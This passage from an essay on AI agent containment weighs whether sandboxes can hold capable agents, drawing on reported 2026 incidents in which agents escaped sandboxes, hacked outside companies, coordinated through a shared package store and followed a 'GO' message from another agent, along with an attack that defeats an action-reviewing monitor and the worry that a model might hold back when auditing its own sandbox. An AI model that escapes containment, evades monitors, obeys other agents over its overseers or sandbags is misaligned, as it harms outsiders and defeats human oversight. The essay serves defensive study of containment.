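One objection is that specialists were involved in several of the failures of 2026. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), top AI labs trust the start-up Irregular, whose tests let models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI onto the internet. Willison (2026) relays a report that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies in May, during one of Irregular's tests.

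OpenAI had its own security staff, yet its agents got out of a sandbox that the company had "tested and validated", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* also reports an unintended gap in a container setup, as an example of how easily even security-conscious teams can leave such gaps.

These cases show that expertise isn't enough, but it may still make a difference. Nobody has counted the sandboxes that specialists built without incident, or those that novices built with unnoticed faults. AI companies also bring in specialists for their riskiest tests, so specialists would be involved in many of the serious incidents even if they were much better than everyone else. The cases at Irregular are not independent evidence, since several customers relied on the same supplier.

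The kind of expertise matters too. Someone who can design a hacking challenge may not know how to run a sealed network, and neither skill prevents two companies from misunderstanding each other about the internet connection. Irregular stressed, fairly, that its case was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated cyber action, but this makes the oversight harder to excuse.

### Safe defaults

A second reply is that novices don't need security expertise if experts have already built it into the tools. The OpenBSD operating system runs the compression program xz in a sandbox by default, so users get this protection without having to know about it. Linux has more capable sandboxing features, but *Playing in the Sandbox* notes that xz is less restricted there. The attackers who planted a backdoor in xz did not target OpenBSD, but the same technique would have been less useful on that system.

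AISI applies the same idea to agent testing. It says that evaluation infrastructure is rarely documented and that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of it from scratch. Its *Engineering Playbook* shares its methods and, where possible, its code, including a layer that matches the strength of the isolation to the risk of the work. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. It said that Inspect's features, including secure sandboxes for agents, would have taken months to build.

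The password studies suggest that copying code can help novices. Yardim and colleagues report that every participant in the 2018 experiment who copied code from elsewhere submitted a secure solution. But the benefit depends on whether the first version novices find is a good one. In a study by Acar and colleagues, summarised on a University of Maryland project page, developers who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow did worse on security tasks than those who used the official Android documentation.

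The protection also has to be on from the start, because an optional safeguard mostly helps people who already know they need it. In Naiakshina's experiments with students, half the participants used a framework that offered secure password storage as an option, and the rest had to program it themselves. In the 2017 experiment, the students who weren't told to store passwords securely left them readable, even when the framework offered secure storage.

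Defaults work best for ordinary setups. The invented team needs a shared folder, a mirror and a cloud key. Each is an exception to a sealed container, and no general default can determine whether it is acceptable. But a default can make the exceptions visible, for instance by blocking startup until someone gives a reason for each one. A novice team could then ask a professional to review a short list of exceptions instead of the whole setup.

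### AI models as auditors

AI models can now do much of the searching for security flaws that once required a professional. Anthropic and OpenAI already use their own models this way, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident found several flaws that no human tester had reported. A model can also spend days on repetitive work against a single server, which the testers in *Understanding Hackers' Work* would not do.

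A team with a strong model may therefore be better at finding faults in a given setup than a team with an average professional. A model can also keep up with changes to the setup. According to OpenAI, accidental gaps often come from human error, from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from a "lack of security context" when somebody changes a system that doesn't look relevant to security. An automated test can run after every change, including changes made by people who don't know they could affect security.

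But an auditor needs to know what the sandbox is supposed to allow. If the team asks a model whether the container can reach the internet directly, the model can correctly answer "no" without examining the mirror. The model also can't tell from the settings whether the team meant the cloud key to read other projects' files. Somebody has to write down the intended boundary, including the systems beyond it, and that is much of what the professional's asset list and threat model provide.

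Somebody also has to act on the findings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about its training environments as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in use too long. A team without the security training to judge findings may also dismiss correct ones, or may stop work over trivial ones until it starts ignoring all findings.

False confidence is another risk. Yardim and colleagues describe an earlier study by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 students and professional developers solved security-related tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure. The assistant used a far weaker model than today's, so the finding about less secure code may no longer hold. The participants' overconfidence is still a reason to ask an AI auditor for its test results as well as its verdict.

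### Training, time, authority and ownership

At Anthropic, the problem was partly a lack of time. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to decide every flagged case. Its reviewers presumably knew what to look for but had too much to review. A month-long freeze gave the teams time to fix and recertify the environments they had built.

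People without security backgrounds can also do a lot of security work when they have clear instructions. In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. The wider effort blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, retired shared internal services and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems.

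But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had the expertise, staff and management attention, but the open path was in an environment that belonged to somebody else. More training for the project's staff would not have put that environment on their list, though naming an owner for each external test might have.

On 27 June, responders at OpenAI had the skill to trace the alert to its source, but the on-call staff then let the run continue. Better training might have changed that decision, but so might a rule that a run must stop until someone shows it is safe. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

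At AISI, the security team noticed the unusual traffic, and the team running the evaluation could quickly tell what the agent was doing. But the earlier decision to accept the risk of open internet access needed an owner and a review date more than it needed another expert.

Security training helps a team notice faults in its sandbox, but the team also needs the authority and ownership to fix them. An agent can exploit a fault whether the team missed it or was not allowed to fix it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team notices half of the faults and fixes half of those, or 25% overall. Training that raises the share it notices to 90% would bring the total to 45%, as would better authority and ownership that raise the share it fixes to 90%. Doing both would bring the total to 81%.

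For the invented setup, a reasonable division of responsibility would be:

- **The machine-learning team** checks that the tasks have solutions, states in the prompt what the agent may and may not do, and reads the transcripts.
- **A security reviewer from outside that team** draws up the asset list with it, tests the network routes and the key, and repeats the tests after every change.
- **The infrastructure team** updates the server, the mirror and the container software by agreed deadlines.
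- **The on-call staff** can stop every run and cancel every key without asking anyone's permission.
- **A senior owner** accepts any remaining risk in writing, sets a date for reconsidering it and approves any restart.

The UK AI Security Institute designed its sandboxing toolkit around a similar split, in which senior responsible owners and technical leads decide case by case what protection an evaluation needs. In a small team, one person may have to fill several of these roles, but someone other than the builder should review the sandbox, since the builder would bring the same assumptions.

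The failures of 2026 suggest that ownership and authority deserve at least as much attention as training. But the organisations that disclosed them all had security specialists on staff or under contract, so their experience mainly shows what can go wrong even with expertise. A team with no security knowledge may not notice a risk in the first place, so its owner can't assign that risk to anyone. Such a team would probably benefit most from having a security professional review the design before the first run, while it is still easy to replace the mirror or narrow the key's permissions.

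## Whether a sandbox is enough for a capable agent

People disagree about whether a sandbox would hold an agent that is good at finding flaws, even after a professional has reviewed the sandbox and the team has fixed every fault the review found. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between two interpretations of the incidents of 2026. AI safety researchers have largely seen a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued ends their developers did not want, while many security engineers have seen badly built sandboxes.

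Here, a sandbox is enough for a task if its owner can accept the remaining risk, assuming the agent will try as hard as it can to escape or misuse its access. The answer can therefore differ between tasks, and the agent's good behaviour is not initially counted as reducing the risk.

### The engineers' case

The argument that a sandbox can be enough runs as follows:

- Security engineers already knew the remedies for the failures of 2026.
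- Strong isolation exists, in the form of small virtual machines and tightly restricted networks.
- Careful engineering can apply that isolation to AI agents.
- A careful team can therefore contain a capable agent.

Several engineers hold some version of this view. Brooker (2026), who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services and helped design Firecracker, argues for containment in *Agent Safety is a Box* under the motto "Keep a lid on it". The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes on the Hugging Face incident, believes that an openly available model from 2025, given a harness built for hacking, could manage the same kind of escape and break into most networks. Ptacek thinks the incident surprised people only because they had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder.

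Johann Rehberger, who studies prompt injection, similarly recommends running unattended coding agents in a container, a VM or an operating-system sandbox, restricting their outbound network access, monitoring them, and keeping home folders and keys out of their reach.

The blogger Alderson had expected trouble from ordinary users' badly configured sandboxes and was surprised to see escapes at the leading AI companies. Alderson suspects the escapes happened because these companies have treated safety mainly as a matter of what the model is willing to do. If that is right, the companies had neglected ordinary security, and the incidents are weak evidence about how well it works when taken seriously.

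The remedies were largely known, but they were easier to see afterwards. Removing OpenAI's package service needed no new technique, but every sandbox has removable components, and it is harder to tell beforehand which one an agent will use to escape. Even an obvious remedy can go unused when people are in a hurry. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's team rebuilt the service in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. A defender of the engineers' case can fairly reply that this is a criticism of OpenAI and not of sandboxes, but that makes the conclusion less useful to teams that also work under pressure.

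Recent testing casts more doubt on the claim that strong isolation is available. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which tested the model GPT 5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine (VM). The model succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The tester attributes this to the amount of software the agent can attack, which even a feature as innocuous as a display increases. Schneier, a security writer, comments that using a VM for this purpose "won't work".

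The result is for off-the-shelf VMs and doesn't transfer directly to Firecracker, which has no display and emulates only a handful of devices. But many teams that say they use a VM are using a general-purpose one with most of its features on. Strong isolation is available to these teams, but they would have to switch to it.

It is harder to settle whether careful engineers can apply strong isolation, because they may not be able to tell when they have succeeded. Schneier's Law holds that anybody can invent a security system that they themselves can't break. If an agent is better at finding flaws than the people who built its sandbox, their failure to break it is weak evidence that it is secure, and they need help from outside reviewers or other models.

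### The problem as stated in 2017

That rule appears in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), which set out the problem before capable agents existed. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. It assumes that such a system might try to falsify its tests, gain resources and copy itself to other computers.

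Babcock and colleagues agree with critics that containment is not a long-term solution. They see it as a tool for testing and developing systems with more lasting safety properties, such as value learning and corrigibility. A system with value learning learns what people value and acts on it. A corrigible system helps people find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. A system with both properties would not need a container, but Babcock and colleagues expect developers to get these properties wrong at first.

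As evidence against relying on existing products, Babcock and colleagues cited a public catalogue of software flaws. Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked up had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to believe that the products would then withstand an intelligence greater than a human's.

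The agents of 2026 fall between those two cases. They are not the all-round superhuman adversary in the paper, but at OpenAI they found flaws that no human tester had reported. Fixing every flaw a human could find would therefore give less assurance now than it would have in 2017.

Babcock and colleagues sort containment by what it costs the researchers:

- **Light containment** is simple and convenient. It includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes.
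- **Medium containment** adds modest costs. Examples are live outside supervision that staff test with drills, specialised hardware, and measures to stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
- **Heavy containment** is meant to withstand a superintelligence and severely limits the AI's use. One example is to allow only a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone reads them.

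Most of the sandboxes companies now give their agents would count as light containment. The paper predicted this, since researchers who do not think they are close to AGI tend to refuse anything more burdensome, and those in a race would fall behind if they adopted heavy containment.

The paper also foresaw that a carefully engineered container could fail later, when a researcher runs into a limitation and breaks something critical to security to get round it. Graphics processors are one likely cause, because AI work depends on them but their driver software is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware. If a team designs a strict sandbox without asking what its colleagues need, those colleagues may weaken it within a few months.

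### The case against

The opposing argument is that agents need openings in the sandbox to be useful, that all large software has unknown flaws, and that agents are getting better at finding them. If so, a capable agent that does useful work for long enough will find a way to do harm.

The need for openings in the sandbox has grown quickly. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now gives this access routinely, because it would lose more than before by not using capable agents. According to CoSAI, a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, but a separate control has to determine what the agent may do there. In its example, an agent with access to gym reservations had limits on which service it could call, but not on whose reservation it could change.

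The best reply is that an owner can often narrow an opening until its misuse does little harm. A coding agent's only opening might be the patch it returns, which a person can review before it takes effect. This works wherever the agent's actions can be checked before they have consequences. An agent that writes to customers has no such check unless somebody reads each message before it is sent, and then the agent saves much less time. The need for openings is therefore a serious objection to sandboxing for some kinds of work and a minor one for others.

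At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers this one half of a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The other half is text that hijacks any agent that reads it. OpenAI researchers have released evidence that models will pass on hidden, self-copying instructions, although Green has not yet seen a case outside the laboratory.

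Green concludes that replacing the package store with email, chat or shared documents, and OpenAI's test agents with people's personal assistants, would create exactly the conditions a worm needs. The worm could spread even if every sandbox worked as designed, because each assistant would only be reading and sending messages it is allowed to. A stronger boundary around each agent would not help, but the owner could slow the worm by limiting whom an assistant may write to without approval.

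Sandboxes almost certainly have unknown flaws, but a flaw matters only if the agent can reach it and gains something by using it. Hardening the sandbox and keeping valuable things off its host therefore reduce the risk, but they don't remove it, because the agent always needs a kernel, a processor and a channel for its results.

As agents become more skilled, defenders can use the same models to find flaws in the sandbox. Once a flaw is fixed, a hostile agent can't use it, and software has a finite number of flaws. But defenders have to find and fix every serious flaw within the agent's reach, because the agent needs only one usable path. A new model under test may also be better at hacking than any model that has already audited the sandbox. Anthropic's rule that the model under test should attack the sandbox first deals with this, provided that the model does its best. If it held back,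 the team would have false confidence in the sandbox.

Ptacek's remark also complicates this argument. If a model from 2025 could have done the same, the weak sandbox explains more of the Hugging Face incident than models' growing skill does. It would also mean that many ordinary companies' networks are already open to agents far less capable than the best ones.

Neither argument settles the question for all work. The engineers make a convincing case that a sandbox is enough for a task with a small, checkable output and no need for live connections. The case against is convincing for an agent with broad access to other people's systems, because the agent can do harm through that access without any flaw in the sandbox.

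### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth seems to address the risk of unknown flaws: if no single boundary is reliable, an owner can use two. For example, if each layer fails against a determined agent 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both layers fail together 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers at once. That cause occurs 0.1% of the time. Each layer also fails independently about 0.9% of the time, and both do so at once in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of cases, or about 0.008%. In total, both layers fail together about 0.11% of the time, which is about eleven times the rate for fully independent layers.

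Adding another layer hardly helps if the same cause defeats it as well:

| Arrangement | All layers fail together |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 0.01% |
| Two layers, a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared by all three | 0.100% |
| Two layers, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.059% |

For a team with the arrangement in the second row, buying a third product would reduce risk by about 7%. Halving the shared cause would reduce it by about 45%, and might require only a second administrator account.

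Shared causes are common in real setups:

- One administrator account can change both the sandbox and the network filter.
- One supporting service, such as a package store or a system for name lookups, serves agents on both sides of a boundary.
- The host's kernel enforces both the container's limits and the limits on the program that watches it.
- One supplier or one engineer set up both layers and misunderstood the same requirement.

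OpenAI's package service is the clearest case from 2026. The block on internet access and the separation between agents both depended on that service, so they were not independent limits, and the agents defeated both by misusing it.

Babcock and colleagues recommended combining dissimilar mechanisms for this reason. They grouped sandboxing tools into categories such as physical isolation, restricted programming languages, process sandboxes and virtual machines. Tools in the same category tend to have similar strengths and limits, so adding a second one helps less. By this reasoning, a container inside a VM is a better pair than a container inside another container. Even dissimilar tools may depend on the same account or service, so a team should list what each layer relies on and identify anything they share. It can then disable or take over the shared component in a supervised trial to see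 whether either layer still holds.

The calculation also assumes that each run starts afresh. Suppose 300 agents attack the same two independent layers. If no agent can learn from another, the chance that at least one gets past both layers is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose the first agent to defeat one layer leaves its method where later agents can find it, so that they only have to defeat the other. Two successes across the 300 runs, one for each layer, are then enough, and the chance of that is about 80%.

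The layers are equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from letting progress accumulate. That is why it is important to separate runs and wipe what they leave behind. Babcock and colleagues expected alarms inside a layered system to help in the same way, because developers can shut the AI down after a failed attempt, before it builds on what it has learned. They also warned that developers may ignore or disable alarms that seem to go off for no reason.

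The 1% is only an assumption. Engineers can measure how often a disk fails, but a software flaw either exists or doesn't, and if an agent knows of one that works, the layer fails every time. The figure therefore mostly reflects the owner's uncertainty about whether a usable flaw exists, and it should rise when a more capable model arrives.

### The agent's own conduct as a layer

Unlike the agents considered so far, most agents don't try their hardest to get out, and their restraint could count as another layer of protection. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. It found that attempts can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions of the released ChatGPT product. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent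 Claude models still often reach outside deliberately weakened sandboxes, but do so much less when given simple guidance such as a description of the sandbox and its rules.

AISI, by contrast, holds that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. AISI's own incident shows how this dependence can develop unintentionally. The agents had open internet access and no instruction against deceiving people, so the models' alignment training was the main safeguard protecting the public.

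A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but it can still leave some attackers when there are many runs. Suppose that 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack their infrastructure under test conditions. A hundredfold reduction leaves ten. If one of them finds a way out and can leave a message for the others, the remaining restraint may not last.

In OpenAI's account, one agent recognised that its task did not authorise it to harm real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join. Conduct therefore varied between agents, and a message from an unfamiliar agent could change what an agent did.

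This also makes an agent's good conduct a poor choice for a layer of defense independent of the sandbox. An impossible task or a misleading message can affect the conduct of hundreds of agents at once. In a prompt injection, the same hidden text can overcome the agent's restraint and direct it to any gap in the sandbox.

An agent's conduct is also often least reliable where the owner most needs a sandbox, in tests of hacking ability, because these usually run without a released product's safeguards. Testers may be able to recover some of the benefit by giving the agent clear instructions about which systems it may attack, even with the filters that refuse hacking tasks switched off. The hundredfold figure doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain, because it combines the effects of the harness and the instructions.

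A second model, controlled by the owner rather than the agent, can add a related layer of protection by reviewing each action. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the July incident. But Rehberger reports that an attack on auto mode, the reviewer in Claude Code, works about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked Claude from doing so. Willison cites these results as a reason to sandbox agents even when they are monitored in other ways.

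An owner should consider an agent's good conduct when estimating how often to expect trouble, but not when deciding whether the boundary is strong enough. Anthropic's description of risk separates the likelihood of a failure, which training and safeguards have reduced, from the possible damage, which grows with the agent's abilities and access. If training made a failure ten times less likely while new access made it a hundred times more damaging, the expected harm would rise tenfold. An owner who grants an agent more access because its conduct has improved may therefore end up less safe. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's caution that measures aimed at conduct do not replace configuring and patching the sandbox.

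AISI's principle has a limit, though, because no firewall can distinguish a helpful email from a manipulative one if both go to a permitted address. When an agent has that kind of access and nobody checks each action, its conduct is the main protection, whether or not the owner chose to rely on it. An owner who wants to follow AISI's principle strictly has to withdraw the access or have each action checked before it takes effect.

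### What high-risk tests can give up

Withdrawing access costs something, most of all in tests of dangerous abilities, where AISI had allowed open internet access for the sake of realism. A test under tighter conditions may report that a model is less dangerous than it is, and somebody may then release the model on the strength of that result. For high-risk work, evaluators have four main alternatives:

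| Option | Cost in realism | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No network | The agent can't look things up or fetch tools, so the test may understate its ability | Staff have to install everything beforehand, and tasks that need a live service are impossible |
| Simulated services | The copies lack the detail of real systems, and an agent that recognises them may behave differently | Building and maintaining them takes skilled work, and they cover only what somebody thought to include |
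| Narrower tasks | The test leaves out the combining of steps, which real attacks depend on | Results are quick and easy to check, but don't add up to a measure of the whole ability |
| Not running the test | Complete, since there is no result | The developer learns nothing about the ability and has to decide about release without it |

Removing the network gives the most protection for the least work. It would have stopped Anthropic's incidents at Irregular as well as AISI's, since each depended on a working internet connection. But Babcock and colleagues point out that physically disconnecting a machine doesn't stop an AI from tampering with its test, its monitors or the hardware. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, adds that attackers can sometimes breach even disconnected systems, through ingenuity or with somebody's help. For most evaluations, these risks are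 smaller than those of an open connection.

Simulated services can restore some of what a test loses when it is disconnected from the internet. The evaluator can build a fake company network, code-hosting site and package library for the agent to attack without reaching anyone's real systems. AISI's tests already used simulated networks as targets, and the trouble came from also having a connection to the real internet. The simulated tasks also have to be solvable, because an impossible task that would only waste a run in a disconnected sandbox may lead the agent to somebody else's server in a connected one.

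An evaluator can test whether a model can find a certain type of flaw by giving it one program, no network and a short time limit. But such a narrow test would not have revealed the ability that mattered most in July, when agents chained several flaws together and divided the work among themselves. Measuring that ability requires long tasks with many parts, which also give an agent the most opportunity to attack its sandbox.

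Evaluators could estimate how much the restrictions lower a model's score by running a weaker, better-understood model on the same harmless tasks with and without internet access. If access raised the score from 40% to 50%, they would have a rough correction for a stronger model that they test only offline. The correction might be too small, since a stronger model may make better use of the internet, but readers would know to treat the offline score as a lower estimate.

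Skipping the test makes sense when it needs a live connection and the team could not detect and stop a run that went wrong. OpenAI went further after July and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while the company checked its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI says the work came at significant cost and delayed its research.

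Skipping a test protects outsiders only if the model also stays out of use, because a released model will operate on real networks without the evaluator watching. Waiting to test also leaves defenders less prepared. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and defenders need to know what such models can do.
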